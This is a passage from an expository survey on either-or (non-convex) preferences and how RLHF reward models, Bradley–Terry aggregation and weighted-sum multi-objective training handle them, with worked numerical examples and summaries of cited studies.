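The same caution applies to *Revealing a preference for mixtures* (Feldman and Rehbeck, 2022), which found that people often choose mixtures. Feldman and Rehbeck gave 144 students 79 tasks, each with a slider that ran from one lottery to another. The prizes were $2, $10 and $30. Under expected utility theory, a person values a lottery by multiplying the value of each prize by its probability and adding the results. That value changes steadily along the slider, so the best choice is at one end unless every position is equally good. Yet 136 of the students chose a mixture at least once, 44.6 percent of all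 choices were mixtures, and only one student's choices fitted expected utility theory.

Students might have left the slider near the middle, where it started, out of laziness or to please the experimenters. Feldman and Rehbeck simulated people who did so, and every real student came closer to having a consistent preference than 95 percent of the simulated ones. Choosing an end of the slider doesn't show that a student had non-convex preferences, because the slider is a straight budget and people with convex preferences can choose its ends too.

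For each of two pairs of lotteries, Feldman and Rehbeck also asked the students to choose between the two lotteries three times in a row, with a slider that could stop only at its ends. Students who had put the slider near the middle when it moved freely tended to switch between the lotteries, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.33. This matters when inferring goals from repeated behaviour. A couple who take the train on half their trips and fly on the other half may like variety, but averaging their trips would give (1,1), which they never chose.

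### One person with two peaks, or several people?

Engineers often pool comparisons from many people without recording who gave which answer. A gap can then disappear from the data. Imagine two towns in which people rank going by train, going by plane and splitting up:

| Town | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First | train, split, plane | plane, split, train |
| Second | split, train, plane | plane, train, split |

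In both towns, every comparison between two options comes out fifty-fifty. But nobody in the first town ranks splitting up last, while half of the second town does. Anonymous pairwise comparisons could not distinguish the towns, however many were collected, but a full ranking from each person would.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, take up this problem for robots. In one of their examples, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves, and its users disagree about which. Each user has a reward function, a rule that scores what the robot does, and the robot doesn't know which user gave an answer. Drawing on earlier theory, Myers and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons can fail to separate the reward functions, while rankings of K options can separate M of them if

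M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six options are enough for two reward functions, and eight for six reward functions. The guarantee assumes that users' answers follow a standard model of noisy ranking and that the robot can collect any number of rankings.

In a lunar lander simulation, pairs of artificial users with different reward functions answered fifteen questions, ranking six flights in each. The error of a model with two reward functions fell with more answers, while a model with one typically did not improve.

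The limit on pairwise comparisons has exceptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, studied two groups whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which option i beats option j with probability cᵢ/(cᵢ + cⱼ), where the c's are the options' scores. They proved that with at least five options, pairwise comparisons alone determine both groups' scores, except in cases that have zero probability if the scores are drawn at random. They also proved that rankings of four options are enough for two groups, so the six in the formula above is sufficient but not necessary. Three options are too few even with full rankings, according to a result cited in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). Full rankings can separate the two towns only because everyone there answers without error.

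These proofs assume that there are exactly two groups and that the probability of every answer is known precisely. Someone who has a few hundred answers and doesn't know how many groups there are can conclude much less.

"Multimodal" in this work means that there are several reward functions, rather than one reward function with two peaks. Myers and colleagues mention a usually timid driver who becomes more aggressive when in a hurry. This driver switches between two reward functions, and on a given day may want only one kind of driving. Another driver, waiting to turn across traffic, might think on every trip that it is fine to wait and fine to go decisively, but dangerous to creep halfway out and hesitate. This driver has a single reward function with a dip in the middle.

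Pairwise comparisons are enough for the second driver. "Waiting is better than hesitating" and "going is better than hesitating" together show the dip, provided we know that the same person gave both answers. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, therefore treats the two problems separately, using pairwise comparisons to learn one flexible reward function and rankings to learn several.

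Confusing the two cases leads to mistakes. Myers and colleagues assume that each reward function is a weighted sum of measured features. If boldness is the only feature, with waiting at 0, hesitating at ½ and going at 1, then every such function ranks hesitating between the other two. Such a model could represent the second driver only as a timid person and a bold person taking turns, and both of them would prefer hesitating to the other's favourite, whereas the real driver always ranks hesitating last.

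### What a questionnaire needs

To find a gap, a questionnaire has to show the same person both acceptable options and a blend of them. Egan's surveys did something close to this by setting a moderate policy beside a liberal and a conservative one. The person should say whether each of the three is acceptable, and then compare the blend with whichever of the other two they like less. The wording should make clear that the blend is a single outcome, because the couple will accept "half train, half plane" if they read it as a coin toss.

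Repeated questions and a "neither" option help to rule out other explanations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish firm disagreement from random answering, or from a dislike of both options. Suppose people choosing between a train and a plane split evenly. If everyone is guessing, two answers will differ half the time, whether they come from one person or two. If there are two firm camps, answers from different people will still differ half the time, but each person will always give the same answer. Asking people twice separates these cases, and a "neither" option identifies people who dislike both. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on artificial data, so it is unclear how well this works with real respondents, who may remember their first answer.

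If a person rejects even one blend of two good options, there is a gap, but the goal may not be either-or. The campers by the lake would also refuse the point halfway between two good sites. When outcomes have more than one dimension, the questionnaire should also include some roundabout routes from one good option to the other, like the walk around the shore. The couple's case is simpler because there is only one way to divide two travellers between a train and a plane, so their questionnaire needs only three outcomes: both by train, both by plane, and one by each.

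## What becomes of either-or preferences in human feedback on language models?

Developers who train language models on human feedback rarely ask questions that would reveal a gap, meaning an unacceptable middle ground between acceptable answers. They usually show raters two answers, ask which is better, and use many people's choices to train one reward model. Depending on who the raters are, a language model trained on that reward may avoid the gap, settle on a compromise that few people want, or give everyone the majority's favourite.

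### One rater with a gap, or two camps

Suppose people ask a chatbot a simple question and care only about the length of the reply. Half of them want a brief reply of 20 to 35 words, and the other half want a detailed one of 60 to 90 words. A 48-word reply is too long for the first group and too short for the second. Each person accepts a single range of lengths, which is convex, so no individual has an either-or goal. The gap appears only when we combine the two groups' ranges.

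Now suppose instead that every person would accept either a brief answer or a detailed one, but dislikes 48 words because it is too long to take in at a glance and too short to explain anything. Each of these people has an either-or goal. A chatbot can please all of them by always giving 30 words, always giving 75, or choosing between the two at random. With two equal camps, one wanting brief answers and the other detailed ones, each of those policies pleases people only half the time.

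*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple numerical example of the two-camps problem. Two equally common types of user prefer different answers, and each type values its favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0. Any fixed answer, or any lottery between the two, has an average value of ½, while a system that can tell the types apart and gives each its favourite reaches 1. A chatbot serving two camps therefore needs to know who is asking. If its users instead have an either-or goal, it doesn't need to know this and only has to avoid answers in the middle.

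The word ranges above come from a simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), which had 60 programmed raters in three groups of twenty. One group preferred 20 to 35 words, another preferred 60 to 90, and the third preferred 40 to 60 in a technical, formal style, so a 48-word answer could have suited the third group. A single reward model predicted 46.9 percent of the simulated choices correctly, while separate reward models for three clusters of feedback predicted 67.9 percent. Guessing would get about 50 percent right, so the single model had learned nothing useful, and the experiment is a poor guide to how far a better single model would fall short of separate ones. It also offers no evidence about what lengths real people accept, because the researchers chose the ranges.

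### What real raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual ratings from two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everybody saw at most a slight difference.

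Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
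| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. One person had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. If raters split over such a pair, some may prefer long answers and others short ones. Or they may all want about 150 words and disagree about which answer is further off. Or they may be happy with either length and choose almost at random. Nobody rated a 150-word answer, so the data fit all three explanations.

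It is also unclear how much of the disagreement reflects preferences. Zhang and colleagues think most of it does, since more than 75 percent of the disagreements involved things like length, technical level or an unclear request. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected to make a chatbot helpful and harmless, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), however, cites work that attributes much of this disagreement to random error.

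Whatever the cause, reward models are bad at detecting when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred different answers. The model therefore scored sharply divided pairs much more like clear wins than ties. They also tested whether a small gap indicated disagreement. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Zhang and colleagues' own models, which predict a spread of scores for each answer, scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

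### Several acceptable answers to one question

A comparison shows which answer a person likes more, but not whether the person would accept the other one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked about acceptance directly. They gave 20 Malaysians questions about local culture, language and politics, each with three answers, and let them accept as many as they liked. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions. For 79 percent of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

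One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The answer can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Averaging the two gives 1960, which is wrong, but an answer that gives both dates and explains the difference may be better than either alone. There can be many ways to blend two texts, and some may be acceptable even when others aren't.

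The study also came close to testing a blend. Chua and colleagues had one language model agree with the view expressed in the question, a second disagree with it, and a third weigh both sides diplomatically. Out of 321 times, participants accepted the agreeing answer 212 times (66 percent), the disagreeing answer 220 times (69 percent) and the diplomatic answer 193 times (60 percent). They therefore accepted the diplomatic answer not much less often than the other two.

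These totals also put a lower limit on how often someone accepted both the agreeing and the disagreeing answer but rejected the diplomatic one. Participants accepted all three answers 85 times and exactly two answers 140 times. They accepted the diplomatic answer 193 times, so at most 108 of those acceptances (193 minus 85) came from people who accepted exactly two answers. In at least 32 of the 140 cases, then, the two accepted answers were the agreeing and the disagreeing one. Those cases make up at least 10 percent of the judgments.

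An either-or goal would produce that pattern, but other explanations are possible. The language models didn't always follow their instructions, and all three sometimes hedged on sensitive questions, so the diplomatic answer may not have been between the other two. The diplomatic answer also always came from the same model, and people may have disliked that model's writing. The same arithmetic gives at least 13 cases in which a person rejected only the agreeing answer, which a dislike of middle positions can't explain.

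MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF are less suited to testing for either-or preferences, because their raters see only two answers at a time. No rater in these datasets is asked to judge two good answers and a deliberate blend of them. There is therefore no direct evidence that people who accept either of two answers from a language model would reject a blend.

### What a single reward does with the comparisons

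Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, written with exponentials so that scores can be negative. For answers a and b with scores r(a) and r(b),

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a two-point lead wins 88 percent of the time. The formula doesn't require an answer of middling length to have a middling score. If people accept answers of 30 or 75 words but not 48, the 30-word and 75-word answers can each score 2 while the 48-word answer scores 0. A language model trained to earn high scores will then avoid 48-word answers.

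A single reward can preserve a gap between acceptable answers if all raters share that gap and have seen answers that fall in it. If they only compared 30-word answers with 75-word answers, their comparisons don't determine how the reward model scores a 48-word answer. A network whose scores change smoothly with length might well score it close to the other two.

When raters disagree, a single reward has to combine their views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the reward ranks answers by Borda count if comparisons are unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way, is the average probability that it beats another answer.

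The reason is fairly simple. Training adjusts the scores until, for each answer a, the win rate that the scores predict matches the real one:

Σ P(a beats b) = Σ p(a beats b)

Both sums run over all the other answers b. P is the prediction from the formula above, and p is the share of raters who prefer a to b. If the left side were too small, a higher score for a would fit the data better. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher real win rate.

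A win counts the same whether the winning answer is excellent or only slightly less bad than the other. Suppose 45 percent of raters are in the brief camp, 45 percent are in the detailed camp, and 10 percent want about 48 words. Everyone compares answers of 30, 48 and 75 words in pairs. The raters who want 48 words split evenly on whether 30 or 75 is better. The other two camps prefer 48 words to the opposite extreme but would refuse both. The middle row of this table shows how many comparisons each answer wins.

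| Raters | 30 words | 48 words | 75 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts 30 or 75 but not 48 | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Two camps and a small middle group | 47.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| The same people, if the camps choose at random between answers they would refuse | 58.75% | 32.5% | 58.75% |

When everyone has the same either-or goal, as in the top row, the 48-word answer loses every comparison. In the middle row, it gets the highest score because it is both camps' second choice, although 90 percent of people would refuse it. In the bottom row, the same people accept the same answers as in the middle row. The only difference is that the camps no longer care which unacceptable answer is worse, and this puts the 48-word answer last.

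### When does the compromise win?

The camps in that example are the same size. If one of them grows, its favourite eventually overtakes the compromise. Let m be the larger camp's share of the raters and c the share of the middle group. If the camps still rank 48 words second, the compromise wins (1 + c)/2 of its comparisons and the larger camp's favourite wins m + c/4. The compromise therefore has the highest score when

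m < ½ + c/4

If the middle group makes up 10 percent of raters, the compromise wins the largest share of comparisons only when the larger camp has less than 52.5 percent of raters. If that camp has 60 percent, its favourite wins 62.5 percent of comparisons and the compromise wins 55 percent.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) illustrates the danger of pooling with a drawing in which the combined reward sits in an empty region between clusters of users. As the table shows, this can happen, but only when the camps are nearly equal in size and share a second choice. In Gârbacea's numerical example, 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful qualifications, and the pooled model favours the majority's directness rather than a compromise.

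People also differ in how strongly they feel, and comparisons record this poorly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader, who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
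| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones average only 1. But if each reader's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries win 50.3 percent of their comparisons, while short and long ones each win 49.8 percent. Medium summaries rank first even though the first two types of reader lose a lot from them and the third gains only a little. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and show that it also affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

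They found a similar effect using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric model for their next car. The four possible answers ranged from very likely to not at all likely. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each answer, and calculated the Borda counts from those estimates. The third answer on the scale had the highest count, although each group ranked it only second or third. Nobody asked these people to choose between pairs of answers, so the comparisons are calculated from their survey responses.

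The winner can also depend on which answers developers include in the comparisons, and how often. In the electric-car example, a moderate change in these frequencies changed the winner. In another example, the ranking of two answers flipped when the share of a third rose from 2 to 4 percent, though no rater had changed their mind. This matters for gaps in the acceptable set because a compromise wins comparisons against extreme answers, so adding more extreme answers to the data may make the compromise look better.

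### When does the majority take everything?

The reward model is only half of the process. When developers then train the language model to earn high scores, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and a number β sets the strength of this penalty. Slocum and colleagues show what happens when there are two possible answers and a share p of raters prefer the first. The best policy multiplies the original odds of giving the first answer by

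(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

They say that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose that 80 percent of raters prefer the first answer, that the original model gave both equally often, and that β is 0.1. The odds that the trained model gives the first answer are then 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one, so it gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time. Even if only 55 percent of raters prefer the first answer, the trained model gives it 88 percent of the time.

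People with an either-or goal have no reason to mind this loss of variety. If they are equally happy with 30 words and 75, and the comparisons happen to favour 30 slightly, a model that always gives 30 words still satisfies them. But if one camp wants 30 words and another wants 75, members of the smaller camp will almost never get an answer they like. We can't tell from pooled comparisons whether the loss is harmless or harmful, for the reasons given in the previous section.

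A winning compromise gets the same boost. Suppose there are two camps of 45 percent each and a middle group of 10 percent, and β is again 0.1. If the model started with the three lengths equally likely, after training it would choose 48 words 79 percent of the time. But the boost is small when the compromise has only a tiny lead. In the example with summaries, the share of medium ones would rise only from a third to 36 percent.

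Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control the variety of answers separately. With the right setting, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. This helps to represent different views, but it can satisfy fewer users. Suppose 80 percent of users accept only one answer and the other 20 percent accept only another. Always giving the majority's answer satisfies 80 percent of users, while giving the two answers 80 and 20 percent of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent.

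### How much does this cost on average?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the failures described so far can get, using a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average value that any single policy could give users, divided by the average value that the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 1 means that no policy could do better on average, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average value they could have had.

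Their results depend on how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), so that a larger s means more reliable choices. If each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

When s is 1, people pick the better of those two answers 73 percent of the time and this limit is 1.08. When s is 5, they pick it 99.3 percent of the time and the limit is 2.5. More reliable choices make the limit worse because, when people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, the comparisons no longer show whether they prefer it by a little or a lot.

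Gölz and colleagues also found that RLHF can do much worse than this limit, with distortion that grows exponentially with s in the worst case. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential growth to a mismatch between the distribution of answers that raters compare and the distribution of answers the original model gives. If the two distributions match and developers cap extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is as good as any method can do apart from a constant factor. A mismatch makes some extra loss unavoidable, but the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have different preferences.

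A guarantee of low distortion also helps with gaps, to some extent. If an answer has value 1 for everyone who accepts it and 0 for everyone else, its average value is the share of people who accept it. A compromise that 10 percent accept, when another answer would satisfy 45 percent, has a distortion of 4.5, so a guarantee of lower distortion rules it out. Under these assumptions, people choose at random between two answers that are worth 0 to them, as in the bottom row of the two-camp table, where the compromise lost.

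In the middle row, people consistently preferred one unacceptable answer to another. The same theory can fit this only if the compromise is worth slightly more than 0 and s is very large, and a large s weakens the guarantee. How well RLHF handles gaps between camps therefore depends partly on how carefully people rank the answers they would refuse. The datasets above don't record this.

Low distortion also doesn't mean that most people are satisfied, because the ratio compares the trained policy only with other policies that treat everyone alike. With two equal camps, a policy can have a perfect distortion of 1 and still fail half of its users. Brodkey and colleagues therefore developed a method that accounts for which groups a user belongs to. They tested it on comparisons simulated from real people's ratings of four coffees. In the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared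 with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

### Is half an answer better than a refusal?

If gaps were common in what people want from chatbots, we might expect one between complying with a risky request and refusing it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five responses to such requests: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a suggestion of a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance meant giving general information but leaving out actionable details, without saying so. Each of the 480 participants read eight requests, was told to imagine having a harmless or malicious motive, and rated the responses.

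Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were supposed to have a malicious motive. Average ratings therefore rose from flat refusal to partial compliance to full compliance. Zheng and colleagues also found that language models rarely choose partial compliance and that reward models undervalue it. In this case, training seems to give too little weight to an acceptable middle option rather than promote an unacceptable one.

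OpenAI has tried training models to look for that middle. A model trained on "safe completions" gives the most helpful answer that the safety rules allow, instead of deciding whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares it with a similar model trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated the two about equally safe, with scores of 0.90 and 0.87, and found the safe-completion model more helpful. They were much more likely to prefer it when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Its mistakes were also less serious.

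Mixing two standards in the training data is different from giving a partial answer. In HH-RLHF, half the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half about which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4 percent of the time. The rate was 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the one trained on both. Although the combined model's rate fell between the other two, it was no better at finding a safe, useful middle, since it could only choose between the two answers.

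Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to compare chatbots, but these automated judges don't reliably favor cautious answers either. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers, one that complied and one that refused, where people disagreed about which was better. The automated judge chose the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent, and called the rest ties.

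The evidence that partial answers do well on average is fairly strong, but the averages could hide some gaps. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues saw each kind of refusal only once, each time on a different topic, so nobody judged a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer to the same request. The right response also varies with the request. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is safe to take may be well served by the exact dose or by advice to ask a pharmacist. A vague answer that leaves them to guess the dose could be worse than either.

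## Which outcomes can a weighted sum of objectives never select?

A weighted sum can never select an outcome that lies in a dent in the Pareto front, even if that outcome is the only one a person would accept. Developers often score a language model's answers on several objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, then multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. Whatever weights they choose, a compromise that lies in a dent has a lower total than some other answer.

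### Three options and a moving line

Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool, a football pitch, or a small hall with something for both swimmers and footballers. We can score each option from 0 to 10 for each group, with swimmers first. The pool gets (10,0), the pitch (0,10) and the hall (4,4).

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three options here are on the front, since the pool is worse than the hall for footballers and the pitch is worse than the hall for swimmers.

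Now give the swimmers' score a weight w between 0 and 1, and the footballers' score a weight of 1 − w. The totals are:

- pool: 10w
- pitch: 10(1 − w)
- hall: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Either w or 1 − w is at least ½, so either the pool or the pitch scores at least 5, and the hall is never selected. If the hall scored (6,6), it would be selected whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain this limit geometrically. On a graph of the two scores, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Raising the sum moves the line outwards, and the best option is the last one the line touches. The hall lies in a dent between the pool and the pitch, so whatever the slope, the line passes the hall before it reaches the last option. For the same reason, shopping data could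 not reveal a dent in the walking club's preferences, but here the dent is in what the town can build.

Trying more weights doesn't help, as Alfaris points out in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* recommends setting a minimum for every objective but one and then maximising the remaining one. If the town looks for the best option for swimmers that gives footballers at least 3, it finds the hall. Methods that can reach into dents can take much more computation. In one of Alfaris's examples, two of them took between 18 and 289 seconds, depending on where they started, while a weighted sum produced 15 solutions in 0.4 seconds.

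### A dent is not a gap

Suppose the town council insists on a score of at least 3 for each group. Its acceptable set is convex, because any point between two outcomes that meet both minimums also meets them. The council therefore has no either-or goal, but a weighted sum still never selects the hall, the only acceptable option, because the outcomes the town can build form a non-convex set.

A weighted sum can also fail to rule out compromises that are unacceptable. Suppose the town can split its money freely between the pool and the pitch, and the two scores always add up to 10. The front is then a straight line from (10,0) to (0,10). A different council refuses anything half-built, so it accepts only the two ends. With equal weights, every point on the line scores 5, so the weighted sum doesn't favor the ends over the points between them. With any other weights, it selects one of the ends.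 That satisfies the council, but only by luck, because the weights don't encode its refusal of the points in between.

The weighted sum happens to suit the second council only when the middle option scores poorly. A hall that scores (7,7) has the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.3 and 0.7, but the second council would still refuse it.

| What the town can build | What a weighted sum selects | Council that needs at least 3 for each group | Council that wants one complete facility |
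|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, pitch, or hall at (4,4) | Pool or pitch | Refuses | Accepts |
| Any split along a straight line | Pool or pitch; with equal weights, any split | Refuses, except for some splits | Accepts, except for splits short of the ends |
| Pool, pitch, or hall at (7,7) | Hall, if the weights are not too unequal | Accepts | Refuses |

A dent in the front can therefore protect somebody with an either-or goal, because it pushes the weighted sum towards the ends.

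### Filling the dent with a coin toss

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that turning several objectives into one score has fundamental limitations as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies. They supported this with three new test problems whose Pareto fronts were known.

The main reply is that an agent can choose at random. If the town tosses a coin between the pool and the pitch, the average result is (5,5), which is better than the hall for both groups. If we count such averages as results, the front becomes the straight line from (10,0) to (0,10). The hall is no longer on the front, and a weighted sum can select every point that is.

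Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. They considered problems with finitely many states and actions, where later rewards count for less, and policies that choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The expected total rewards that such policies can reach form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy is a best policy for some choice of weights. Lu, Herman and Yu write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular, and cite Vamplew and colleagues as an early example. Their theorem is one basis for the view, mentioned earlier, that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random.

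In practice, the right weights are hard to set exactly. If w is even slightly above ½, always building the pool maximises the town's weighted sum. At exactly ½, the coin toss, a 90–10 lottery and the certain pool all score 5, so an algorithm could return any of them. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms also favour policies that don't act at random, and such policies can reach only the corners of the front.

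Lu, Herman and Yu solve both problems by adding a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy and multiplied by a number α. If α is 1 and the town's weights are equal, the best policy picks the pool and the pitch 42 percent of the time each and the hall 16 percent of the time. The average result is about (4.8, 4.8), slightly worse than the coin toss. But if w rises to 0.51, the average moves only to about (5.3, 4.4), instead of jumping to (10, 0). In tests on four simulated robots, their algorithm did better than earlier methods based on weighted sums. On the robot they used to test the size of the bonus, making it too large reduced final performance.

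The coin toss fills the dent only if averages are all that matter. For the council that needs at least 3 for each group, the average of (5,5) is high enough, but every actual toss leaves one group with nothing. The hall is still the only acceptable choice, and the theorem doesn't help a weighted sum select it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Tian and Fain, studies agents that apply a non-linear score to each run before averaging. If the score is 1 when both groups get at least 3 and 0 otherwise, the hall scores 1 and the coin toss scores 0. Randomising therefore fails this council, even though its acceptable set is convex, but would satisfy the council with the either-or goal, which wants one complete facility.

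### Scoring by the largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scoring can select the hall without any randomness. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, define it for language models. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best attainable score on each objective, which for the town is (10,10). It then measures how far an option (x, y) falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and keeps only the largest:

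T = max( w(10 − x), (1 − w)(10 − y) )

The best option is the one with the smallest T. With equal weights, the pool and the pitch each fall 10 short on one objective, so T is 5 for both. The hall falls 6 short on both objectives, so its T is 3, and it wins. It wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. On the graph, the points with equal T form a right-angled corner, which can reach into a dent where a straight line can't.

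As with the couple's tickets, the order of scoring and averaging matters. If we average the coin toss's results and then score the average, its T is 2.5, which is better than the hall's. If we score each result and then average the scores, its T is 5, which is worse than the hall's.

Tchebycheff scoring is a way to reach balanced compromises, so it doesn't help with an either-or goal. With equal weights, it picks the hall over the pool and the pitch, and on the straight front it picks (5,5), in the middle of the gap.

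Non-linear scores can also be hard to train with. An appendix to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several that could in principle reach outcomes in dents but failed with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One attempted fix replaced the algorithm's estimates of future reward with the rewards from actual runs, which made the updates too noisy to control.

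### Do language models have dented fronts?

Several recent papers on language models cite dents in the front as a reason to abandon fixed weights, but there is little direct evidence that the dents exist. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, add that the relationship between a model's parameters and its scores is highly non-convex. That is true, but the front can be free of dents even when that relationship is non-convex.

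*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that weighted sums can reach the whole front if each objective includes RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the problem is convex when a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state. The penalty works much like a bonus for randomness, because it stops the model from putting all its probability on one answer. The proof assumes that the model could adopt any policy and that training finds the best one. Real training guarantees neither, so the front could still have dents, though the usual argument that it does is weak.

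Weighted sums can also look worse than they are, because evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced results. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, balancing the quality of the summary against its faithfulness to the post. With evenly spaced weights, the largest jump between neighbouring results was on average 5.9 times the smallest. With weights chosen by their algorithm, the ratio fell to 2.9. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the front irregularly in another alignment task and attributes this to the non-convexity of the network, but a front with no dents can also produce irregular results.

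As an alternative to weighted sums, Kong and colleagues train one expert model per objective and evolve small networks that decide, layer by layer, how much each expert contributes. The evolution keeps candidates that extend the front, without adding up their scores. On three tasks, the method beat other adjustable models by about 20 percent, but it also came first when they judged the results by a weighted sum. A point in a dent never has the highest weighted sum, so at least that part of the improvement must have a cause other than reaching dents, such as better mixing of the experts.

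### When one objective improves at another's expense

A more clearly documented problem is that training on a combined score often improves the easy objectives while a harder one gets worse. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested their own method of combining objectives and nine others, including a weighted sum and a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scoring. They trained three small models to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved.

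The damage depended heavily on the model. Eighteen of the 19 runs used two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On a newer Qwen3 model, only the plain weighted sum had the problem. One of the Qwen2.5 models ended with 54 percent accuracy when Lu and Jiang trained it on accuracy alone, but only 36 percent when they used a weighted sum of all three objectives. On another task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4, which kept them faithful to the source but left out nearly everything in it.

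Lu and Jiang derive a formula for what one small training step does to an objective:

change in objective ≈ step size × covariance of that objective with the combined score

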